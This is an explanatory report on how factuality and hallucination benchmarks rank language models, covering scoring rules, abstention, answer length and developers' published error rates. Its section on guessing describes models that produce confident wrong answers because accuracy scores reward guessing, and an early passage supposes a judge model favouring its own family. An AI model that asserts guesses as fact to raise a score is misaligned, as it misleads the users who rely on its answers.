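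A high correlation between VeriFastScore and VeriScore is weak evidence that their ranking of models is correct. Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore on VeriScore's output, so the correlation partly reflects that training. They acknowledge that VeriFastScore may have learned VeriScore's mistakes. Both scorers also use Google Search results, follow nearly the same definition of a claim and can give credit for irrelevant facts. If VeriScore gives higher scores to models that pad their answers, VeriFastScore probably does too.

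The correlation is also higher because the comparison mixed leading commercial models with small open ones, and the two groups had clearly different scores.

A more recent test compared three independent judges on stronger models. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMUT, which tests 14 models on 1,813 questions about photographs. Each question has a checklist of about 15 items that a complete answer should cover. A judge decides whether the answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each item, and contradictions lower the score more than omissions do.

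As judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models identically. A third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, reversed only four of the 91 pairs of models. Three of those reversals moved a Qwen model up, and the two Qwen models gained more than any others from the change of judge. With only two Qwen models, this could be a coincidence, but a judge that favored its own family would produce the same pattern.

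All three judges used the same checklists, which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted and human annotators revised. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranks first. If the checklists include facts that Gemini is unusually likely to mention, all three judges will score it higher for mentioning them, and their agreement won't reveal the problem. Different people would have to write new checklists to test for this.

Even with a perfectly consistent judge, a test's ranking depends on which property it scores. GAMUT mainly measures completeness, and it ranks GPT-4o eighth because the model misses 54% of the checklist items. GPT-4o contradicts only 3.4% of them, the second-lowest rate. The GAMUT ranking and a ranking by fewest contradictions use the same answers, checklists and judge. Their Spearman correlation is 0.74 across all 14 models but only 0.12 among the top eight.

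## How guessing and declining to answer change the rankings

A model that doesn't know the answer to a quiz question can either guess or decline to answer. Wrong guesses and declined questions both score zero on short-answer accuracy, so a model that guesses will usually rank above an equally knowledgeable model that declines. If the model that guesses also does so often in long text, it will have a high claim-level error rate despite its high quiz rank. This could explain some of the reversals between short-answer and long-form tests.

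### Why accuracy rewards a guess

OpenAI set out the argument in September 2025, in the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and the post of the same name. It has four steps:

1. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. After pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, it will get some of them wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.
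2. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed work this way.
3. Under this scoring, a guess might earn a point and declining never does, so the best strategy is always to guess.
4. Developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks, so the later stages of training don't remove the habit of guessing.

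OpenAI concludes that extra hallucination tests won't solve the problem while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

The third step is arithmetic. A model that guesses on 365 birthdays it doesn't know will get about one right and 364 wrong, and it will score one point more than a model that declined all 365. The fourth step is a claim about what developers do, and OpenAI supports it with argument instead of an experiment. Developers also seem to have more freedom than it implies. In HalluLens, Claude 3 Haiku declined far more quiz questions than Mistral Nemo, although their developers face the same popular benchmarks. But guessing distorts an accuracy ranking even if the fourth step is wrong, because a model that guesses gains points no matter why it guesses.

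A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is right and *p* the penalty for a wrong one. Answering earns q − p(1 − q) points on average and declining earns zero, so answering scores higher on average only when q is greater than p / (1 + p).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (p) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
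| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

OpenAI proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. A single model could then adjust its behavior and do best at every threshold. Without those instructions, a model that guesses often will do better under small penalties and one that often declines to answer will do better under large ones, so neither is better overall.

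### One pair of models, three error rates

OpenAI illustrates the problem with the SimpleQA results of two small reasoning models. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right, got 26 wrong, and declined to answer 52. The older o4-mini got 24 right, got 75 wrong, and declined to answer one. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini has the lower error rate under each of the common definitions.

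| Wrong answers divided by | Where this figure appears | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | OpenAI's SimpleQA reports | 26% | 75% |
| Questions attempted | HalluLens | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | AA-Omniscience | 33% | 99% |

All of these figures have been published under the name "hallucination rate" or a similar name. The size of the gap depends heavily on the denominator. o4-mini's rate is about three times gpt-5-thinking-mini's in the first and last rows, but only 1.4 times when the denominator is attempted questions. That denominator excludes the 52 questions gpt-5-thinking-mini declined, and the model was wrong on more than half of those it attempted.

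The two models tie at a penalty of only p = 0.04, and any higher penalty reverses the accuracy ranking, putting gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. If both knew the same facts, o4-mini's 51 extra attempts would have produced two right answers and 49 wrong ones. The comparison illustrates how guessing can add errors, but these are different models, so it doesn't prove that guessing accounts for the whole difference. The result is consistent with their long answers, where o4-mini's error rate in biographies was about ten times that of gpt-5-thinking-mini.

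The share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly comes closest to measuring a model's tendency to guess, because it leaves out the questions the model can answer. Across the seven OpenAI models, its rank correlation with long-form errors is about 0.59 for biographies, 0.32 for LongFact objects and 0.74 for LongFact concepts, calculated from rounded percentages. Accuracy predicts these errors less well on all three sets. But none of these correlations reaches the 0.79 needed for significance with seven models, and trying several scores makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance.

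The advantage also disappears in HalluLens, where this measure has a rho of 0.37 with long-form precision, compared with 0.49 for accuracy. The main reason is GPT-4o, which gave a wrong answer rather than declining on 91% of the quiz questions it didn't get right, yet wrote the most precise long answers of all 13 models. Without GPT-4o the rho would be 0.66, but the measure is not a very good predictor if it fails on the most precise model.

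### A quiz that charges for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience's headline index subtracts a point for each wrong answer. According to the prompt given to the model, admitting to not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer, but the prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty.

In Jackson and colleagues' launch results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 81% for GPT-5, so Grok 4 scored about ten points higher on the index. Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index with 4.8 points, although its accuracy was lower, at 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

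A model can also lead this index by answering more questions correctly, even if it rarely declines to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with 13 points, and that its accuracy was 14 percentage points above Grok 4's. Those figures imply that it got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong.

The ranking of two newer models depends on the penalty for wrong answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, Argon answered 51% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a rate of 51%. Argon was therefore wrong on about 7% of all questions and Astra on about 19%. With a penalty of one point per error, both score about 44, so Argon is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right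 answer does good.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a harder one, so scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has a different leader on each of its three measures:

| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Index (right minus wrong) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
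| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Fable 5.1's index score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's index score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon leads on a score that combines knowledge with caution, but Argon better fits the description "least likely to hallucinate", which Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) applied to Carbon in its headline.

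A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it has very little knowledge and declines almost every question. On the older question set, the lowest rate Jackson and colleagues listed in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI makes a similar point using a question in Māori. A model with no ability in Māori can simply decline, while one with a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer correctly.

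The main scoreboards have started to change in the direction OpenAI wanted. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted measure of general ability, gives 10% of its weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the share of unknown questions on which the model avoids a wrong answer. These weights don't favor guessing by strong models, even though accuracy counts for twice as much. For example, a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate raises its total by making one more guess only when its chance of being right is above about 59%.

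AA-Omniscience doesn't include any long answers. Argon's tendency to decline short questions rather than guess would help readers of its reports only if it also leaves doubtful claims out of them.

### Whether caution carries over to long answers

HalluLens offers a partial test, because Bang and colleagues recorded how often each of the 13 models declined in both formats.

| Model | Short questions declined | Long prompts declined |
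|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 0% |

The models that decline most often on the quiz also decline most often on long prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two refusal rates across all 13 models. A model's caution therefore seems fairly stable across tasks, at least when the only choice is between answering and refusing outright.

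But every model in the table declines long prompts far less often than short questions. This is partly because the long prompts leave out the more obscure Wikipedia pages, which supply half of the quiz questions, but that can't explain the whole drop. Even if Llama 3.1 8B had declined every question from those pages, it would still have declined 66% of the other questions, nearly three times its rate on long prompts. The same calculation for Claude 3 Haiku gives at least 27%, compared with 9% on long prompts.

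The rest of the drop probably comes from the difference between the tasks. A quiz question requires one specific detail, while a request for a biography lets the model choose details it is more likely to get right. Suppose a model can correctly identify Marta Ellingsen, the invented botanist, as Norwegian but is unsure of her birth year. If asked for the year, it has to guess or decline. In a biography, it can leave the year out or write "in the late nineteenth century".

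A model that hedges or omits details in long text isn't counted as refusing to answer, and a long-form test doesn't record what the model left out. OpenAI lists both as ways a model can signal uncertainty, but its analysis covers only the decision to answer or decline. To measure this kind of caution, a tester would have to ask the model separately about the missing facts and check whether it gets them wrong.

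Refusal rates on short questions are only a rough guide to errors in long answers. In HalluLens, models that declined more short questions tended to have higher long-form precision, but the correlation was weak (rho = 0.38). GPT-4o hardly ever declined and had the highest precision, while Llama 3.1 8B declined the most and ranked tenth in precision.

### Training a model to decline in both formats

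Comparing different models can't separate caution from knowledge, but changing one model's training comes closer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on short-answer and long-form questions together. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely.

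For a short question, a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. Under this rule, answering scores higher on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 10%, a much lower threshold than AA-Omniscience's 50%. A long answer earned 1 point only if a reference text supported every claim in it, with small deductions for bad formatting and for giving too little information.

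The results below are for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. The last two rows and the error rate when attempting an answer are calculated from the published figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims in the biographies with web search.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA accuracy | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| SimpleQA error share | 70.6% | 13.0% |
| SimpleQA error rate when attempting | 96% | 88% |
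| Precision in biographies | 28.7% | 75.7% |
| Claims per biography | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Supported claims per biography | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unsupported claims per biography | 11.8 | 1.9 |

An accuracy ranking would put the untrained version first, even though the trained version's biographies are far more precise. Error share correctly ranks the trained version first. The error rate when attempting does too, but it differs little between the two versions, because the trained one is still usually wrong when it answers a SimpleQA question. It answers far fewer of them, about 15% compared with 73% for the untrained version.

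The trained model's biographies contain half as many claims but a slightly larger number of supported claims, so it didn't become more precise just by saying less. In a version whose reward covered only the final answer and not the reasoning, precision rose to 52.2%, but the number of supported claims per biography fell from 4.8 to about 2.7.

Wang and colleagues also report that the share of biographies with no false claims rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. Most of that 44.2% were refusals, which count as fully correct because they contain no claims. The trained model declined about 30% of the prompts, so only about 14% of prompts produced an error-free biography, or one in five of those it attempted. VeriScore would have given the refusals a precision of zero, and FActScore would have left them out.

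Wang and colleagues say that the caution their models learned on short questions carried over to long answers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the models also trained on long answers, where a single unsupported claim lost them the main reward. Their caution in biographies could have come entirely from that training.

Another of their tests suggests that caution may not carry over from one quiz prompt to another. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model never declined, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. People rarely include such an instruction when they ask for a report. Refusal rates from quizzes that invite models to decline, such as AA-Omniscience, may therefore overstate how cautious the models are in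 ordinary use.

### Reversals between models that rarely decline

Differences in declining can't explain the reversal between o3 and GPT-4o, because both answered nearly every SimpleQA question. AA-Omniscience's definition puts the pair in the right order, because GPT-4o was wrong on 93% of the questions it didn't get right and o3 on nearly 100%. But that gap is too small to suggest that o3's error rate in biographies would be more than four times GPT-4o's.

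The same problem affects most of OpenAI's seven models. Five of them attempted at least 93% of SimpleQA, and their error rates in biographies range from 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking to 37.7% for o4-mini. A model that answers nearly every quiz question may still be selective about what it includes in a biography, where the prompt doesn't specify which facts to cover.

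## How the choice, number and difficulty of claims change the rankings

Two models that answer every quiz question can still have very different error rates in long text, because they can differ in which facts they include and how many. One may include only well-known facts, while the other adds details it is less likely to get right.

### How a model can know more and err more

Suppose models A and B each know 95% of the common facts about a person. A also knows 60% of the obscure facts, and B knows 40%. Both models guess wrongly when they don't know. On a quiz about obscure facts, A wins by 60% to 40%. In a biography, both models make 20 claims about common facts, but A adds 20 about obscure facts and B adds only 4.

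| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a quiz about obscure facts | 60% | 40% |
| Claims per biography | 40 | 24 |
| True claims | 31 | 20.6 |
| False claims | 9 | 3.4 |
| Claim-level error rate | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| F1@32 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

A has the higher error rate, although it is at least as likely as B to be right about any given fact. A's error rate exceeds B's once A includes eight or more obscure claims. With seven, it would be 14.1%, just below B's.

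Which biography is better depends on whether the reader cares more about errors or coverage. A's biography contains 10.4 more true claims than B's and 5.6 more false ones. B's is better only if a false claim does the reader more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a true claim does good. A ranks first on both the quiz and F1@32, which rewards coverage.

Knowing more can raise a model's error rate even when the model chooses its claims carefully, because riskier claims become worth including. If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, a claim is worth including when its chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as on a quiz with a one-point penalty for wrong answers. A's obscure claims are above that threshold and B's are not, so A should include them and B should leave its own out. A would then have an error rate of 22.5% and B one of 5%.

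The example assumes that neither model can distinguish its correct obscure claims from its incorrect ones. A model that could would keep only the correct ones.

### One model at five lengths

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They requested about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words and changed nothing else in the prompt.

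Their checker compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, then runs one Google search for any claim the page doesn't support. On 786 claims from biographies, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

Precision in biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

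The added text is less reliable than these averages suggest, because a long biography still contains the easy facts from the short one. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, about 10.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words are wrong, compared with 5.5% in the 100-word version.

### Why longer answers are less precise

Longer answers could contain more errors because early mistakes lead to later ones, because the model has more preceding text to keep track of, or because it runs out of facts it has learned well. Zhao and colleagues tested all three explanations on biographies.

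A wrong claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but errors in claims further apart were not significantly correlated.

They then put errors into the opening sentence, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the opening sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the second sentence it fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the opening sentence, it rose from 90.8% to 91.2%.

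This is good evidence that small errors don't lead to further errors. However, the errors were fairly mild, since most claims in the altered sentences were still true. A wrong birth date is unlikely to cause other mistakes, but confusing an actor with a politician of the same name could affect the whole biography.

To test the effect of preceding text, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words about a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words about the person's career. They scored only the career section. Its precision stayed between 92% and 93% however long the earlier section was.

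The last test compared responses of about 400 words on one topic with responses of the same length split equally between two topics. Both versions covered the same topics in equal amounts overall. GPT-4o's precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when each response covered two topics. For early life and personal life, for example, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Because the responses were about equally long, neither a build-up of errors nor the amount of preceding text easily explains the difference.

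Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o runs out of its more reliable facts and then gives less certain ones. This explanation fits their results best, but they can't directly observe which facts GPT-4o has stored. Long answers on one topic may also include more true details that are hard to find online, which their checker would count as errors.

The study's main limitation for rankings is that it tested only one model. Length can change the rankings only if models differ in how much they write or in how quickly they lose precision as they write, and testing one model can't measure those differences.

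### What equal length would change

If A and B wrote the same number of common claims and the same number of obscure ones, A would have the lower error rate, as expected from its quiz score.

| Claims in each biography | A's error rate | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's usual mix | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| 20 common and 4 obscure | 10.8% | 14.2% |
| 20 common and 20 obscure | 22.5% | 32.5% |

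Comparing answers of equal length is a fairer test of models' factual knowledge, but people usually read answers at a model's default length, so the error rate at that length better reflects what they see. Publishing both rates would show whether a model's errors come partly from writing too much. If they do, users could reduce them by asking for shorter answers.

Answers of the same length can contain different numbers of claims. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru praises his "commitment to justice and fairness", which adds words but gives a checker almost nothing to verify. Asking each model for a set number of facts would make their answers more comparable.

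Even this wouldn't remove every reversal. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 made about the same number of claims in biographies, but R1 was less precise despite its higher SimpleQA accuracy. R1 may have chosen more obscure facts, or it may recall facts less reliably when it writes at length. Telling these explanations apart requires a test in which every model must state the same facts.

### The same facts, asked alone and together

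Ul Islam and colleagues built such a test, called SLAQ, and ran it on 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The test has five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones.

Every model answered the 3,000 questions one at a time and then responded to 600 longer requests that each combined the five questions on a topic. For example, one request asks for an account of the Punic Wars that covers when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who led the Carthaginians in the second war, and what he famously crossed Italy with.

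For nearly every model, correctness matched between the two formats on 73% to 78% of facts. Two wrong answers count as a match even if they differ, and such pairs made up most of the matches. Some matches would occur by chance. A model that got 40% of the facts right in each format would match on 52% of them even if the two results were unrelated.

The match rate doesn't show whether the models' ranking stays the same, and ul Islam and colleagues don't report a rank correlation between short and long accuracy. In their results, correctness differs between formats for about 22% to 27% of facts, so a typical model can't lose more than about 27 points of accuracy. The models' average accuracy across the two formats ranges from about 25% to 50%, so losses of that size could reorder many of them if the losses varied enough from model to model.

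SLAQ removes the choice of claims, so if the order did stay mostly the same, that choice would be a more likely source of reversals than a difference in how well models recall facts in long text. But results from models this small may not apply to o3 or GPT-4o, because covering five questions in one answer may be much harder for a model with 1 billion parameters than for a leading one. SLAQ also counts an omitted fact as wrong, so a model can score badly in the long format without stating anything false.

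Accuracy in the long format fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. It was 57% after four correct answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. Ul Islam and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that errors lead to further errors, which conflicts with what Zhao and colleagues found.

A simpler possible explanation for the streaks is that some topics are easier than others. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly popular, so the next answer has about a 60% chance of being right. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, and the chance is 24%. These figures are close to SLAQ's, so similar streaks can occur without one error causing another.

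Zhao and colleagues largely avoid this problem. They test for runs of errors by comparing each claim with the average for the same response, and they change the early error directly by altering the opening sentences.

Difficulty could also explain the drop from the first fact to the fifth. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, which usually start with basic facts, so the fifth question may often be harder than the first. Asking a model each question separately and comparing its accuracy on the first and fifth would test this.

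### Training a model to leave out doubtful claims

Another way to study the choice of claims is to change what a model includes without teaching it new facts. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, did this with five small models. Their method has four steps:

1. The model reasons through a question and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims have support.
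3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping the information from reliable steps and removing or softening the rest.
4. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers, so that it learns to label its own reasoning and write its answer accordingly.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting in step 3 raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that the original reasoning and answer fully supported 96% of the rewritten versions, so almost all of the gain came from selecting claims rather than adding information. But this selection relied on a fact-checker with web search to decide which steps were reliable.

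After training, the models had to make that decision themselves. The table gives averages over five sets of long-answer prompts.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 64.1% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
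| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |

Precision rose by 7.5 to 10.6 points in every model. Recall fell in the three Qwen models but rose in the two Llama models. The Llama models had no built-in reasoning, so Luo and colleagues first trained them to reason, which may account for some of their gain.

The trained Qwen3-8B has higher precision than the untrained Qwen3-14B (70.8% against 62.7%) but lower recall (73.1% against 79.9%). The smaller model makes fewer errors but gives less correct information, which resembles the difference between B and A. Luo and colleagues report that training also improved results on PopQA, a short-answer quiz, so such a quiz might detect part of the change.

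The training's effect on claims is clearest in biographies, where Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 30.7% to 45.6% while its recall fell from 65.2% to 57.9%. Those averages imply that the model made roughly 11% fewer supported claims and 53% fewer unsupported ones.

On other prompts, recall may understate how much correct detail the models left out. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but recall is capped at K supported claims, so an answer that loses some and still has at least K keeps the same recall.

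Luo and colleagues also confirmed that the reliability labels affect what a model writes. Answers grew longer when they relabelled unreliable steps as reliable, and shorter when they did the opposite.

Raising the cut-off for calling a step reliable removed more false claims but also removed useful information. Combined scores for precision and recall were highest when a step needed support for about 40% to 50% of its claims. The best cut-off would be higher for a reader who minds errors more than omissions.

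### Lists and harder questions

List questions fall between short-answer questions and long text, because the question determines which facts belong in the answer but the number given depends on the model. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. One question asks which works performed by Dua Lipa were nominated for a choreography award, and in which years. In the paper's example, a model gives two of the four correct items and nothing false, so its precision is 100% but its recall is 50%.

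ListQA's main score combines precision and recall, so missing answers lower it as well as wrong ones. The main results don't include single-answer scores for the same models. Only three of the models have closed-book scores on the FACTS Leaderboard, too few to compare the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost tied on both tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores lower on each.

ListQA is better for testing whether harder questions change how models rank when they all answer the same questions. Its simple questions require only a list, while its complex ones also require details about each item, such as who received an award nomination and whether they won. Every model scored lower on the complex questions, with GPT-5.4 falling from 44.5% to 24.9%.

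The models' ranking hardly changed between the simple and complex scores. Spearman's rho between the two is 0.99 across the 31 models in the main results and also 0.99 among the ten models with the best simple scores, so the agreement doesn't come only from separating strong models from weak ones.

Complex questions are harder partly because they ask for more details about each item, so this result may not hold for obscure facts. In HalluLens, obscure facts raised some models' error rates more than others', so obscurity may change the rankings more than the number of details does.

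Harder questions can change the gaps between models even when they don't change the order. A and B would tie at 95% on a quiz about common facts, but they are 20 points apart on obscure ones. Removing easy questions, as OpenAI did for SimpleQA, therefore makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but it can also exaggerate the difference a reader would notice. If A and B both wrote 20 common claims and 4 obscure ones, their error rates would differ by only 3.4 points.

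Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that list length had only a modest effect on scores, which fits the finding that preceding text doesn't make GPT-4o less accurate. Every model did better on questions about timeless facts than on questions limited to a particular period.

They also gave nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, which raised scores by 34 to 65 points. Most errors therefore came from missing knowledge rather than trouble writing lists. The rankings with and without the page had a rank correlation (rho) of 0.88, but rho was only 0.30 among the five models ranked third to seventh without the page. Scores without the page predicted which models would be best and worst with it, but not the order of those in between.

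### From one model to a reversal between two

The experiments on length and on leaving out doubtful claims show that a model's error rate can change substantially when it makes different claims, even if it learns few or no new facts. Nobody has shown experimentally that differences in the choice of claims cause the ranking reversals between models.

The explanation fits Mistral Nemo and Claude 3 Haiku best, because nearly all of Nemo's extra claims in long text were unsupported. Shortening Nemo's answers would help only if it removed those claims.

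The evidence is weaker for o3 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error rate in biographies rose by only four points when the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, while o3's error rate in OpenAI's test was almost 19 points higher than GPT-4o's. Length could explain a gap that large only if o3 wrote far more than GPT-4o or ran out of reliable facts much sooner. Otherwise, o3 must have chosen riskier claims at a similar length or recalled facts less reliably while writing.

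Researchers could test this directly by turning every claim in both models' biographies into a short question and asking both models all of them. If o3 did well on questions from GPT-4o's biographies but both models did badly on questions from o3's, the choice of claims would explain much of the reversal. If o3 correctly answered questions about facts it had got wrong in its own biographies, the problem would be that it fails to recall facts it knows when writing long text.

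## What published truthfulness claims can and cannot show

Developers often cite one or two percentages as evidence that a new model makes fewer factual errors than the last one. A phrase such as "fewer hallucinations" can refer to any of six measurements, which support different conclusions about errors in long text.

| What the developer measured | What it supports about long text |
|---|---|
| Quiz accuracy | A weak guess about which model makes fewer errors, and nothing about how many |
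| Quiz errors | A rough idea of how readily the model guesses when a question demands one fact |
| Claim-level errors on public prompts | An error rate for similar prompts, at the same answer length and with the same access to search |
| Claim-level errors on real conversations | An error rate for typical users of that product |
| Share of responses with a serious error | The chance that a typical answer contains at least one serious error |
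| Average over several tests | Better performance on that mix of tests, but nothing about a particular kind of writing |

Outsiders can repeat a test that uses public prompts, but when a company tests a model on its own user conversations, they have to trust the company's sampling and grading.

### The GPT-5 launch

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it published every measurement in the table below except the average in the last row, which can be calculated from the rows on incorrect and correct claims. For the conversation test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT use and let the models search the web. A grading model, also with web access, checked the responses for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* charts the results for four models.

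| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA accuracy, without search | 55% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Incorrect claims | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Incorrect claims per response | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

gpt-5-thinking's claim-level error rate was 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its responses contained a major error. Its SimpleQA accuracy was only one point higher, so someone who read only that score would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. Its SimpleQA error share was lower too, but only by 13%.

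The two tests differ in search access as well as format, so some of the improvement may come from better use of search results. That can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-5-thinking also made far fewer errors than o3 in biographies written without search.

Per response, gpt-5-thinking made about 6% fewer correct claims than o3 and about 70% fewer incorrect ones, so it didn't lower its error rate simply by saying less.

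gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o is less clear. Its claim-level error rate was 26% lower, but its responses also contained 13% fewer correct claims. On average, a reader lost more than two true claims for each false one avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful the missing claims were, which OpenAI didn't measure. The improvement may not extend to use without search either, since gpt-5-main's error rate in biographies was slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

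GPT-4o made far fewer errors than o3 in biographies written without search, but their error rates were almost the same in ChatGPT conversations with search. Search probably explains much of the change, since it also sharply reduced o3's errors in biographies. A claim-level error rate from one free-text test can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate in another with different kinds of prompts or search settings.

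These responses are also fairly short, averaging about seven to nine claims each. At the same error rates, a report with 60 claims would contain about three errors if gpt-5-thinking wrote it and about eight if o3 did. Precision tends to fall as answers get longer, so the actual numbers could be higher.

### How far to trust the grader

OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is plausible because a model with web access can look up obscure details that a person might not check.

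But the numbers don't fit this reading well if the checked claims came from ordinary conversations. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as incorrect, so in such a sample, claims that only the grader called incorrect could make up at most 13%, or about half of the 25% on which it disagreed with people. In the remaining disagreements, the grader would have accepted claims that people called incorrect. OpenAI may have deliberately included many claims that the grader had flagged, but its account of the check doesn't describe the sample.

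Even so, grader error could explain the whole gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking only if the grader wrongly flagged about eight more of every 100 claims from o3 than from gpt-5-thinking. That seems unlikely, but OpenAI gives one agreement figure for the whole check instead of one for each model, so readers can't rule out a smaller bias.

### The October 2025 update

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The hallucination section of OpenAI's addendum on the update gives only SimpleQA results. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so the three-point rise is probably not due to chance.

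The updated model's SimpleQA scores are the same as GPT-4o's at the GPT-5 launch. On ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4o had a claim-level error rate of 12.9%, compared with 9.6% for gpt-5-main. The SimpleQA scores don't show how much of that improvement, if any, the update kept. OpenAI could have found out by running its conversation test again.

### When a lower error rate means more errors

The number of false claims in a response is the number of claims multiplied by the claim-level error rate. A model with a lower error rate than its predecessor can therefore still produce more false claims if its answers are long enough. The example is invented, and its last row assumes that errors occur independently.

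| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 10 | 20 |
| Claim-level error rate | 10% | 7% |
| True claims per response | 9.0 | 18.6 |
| False claims per response | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Responses with at least one error | 65% | 77% |

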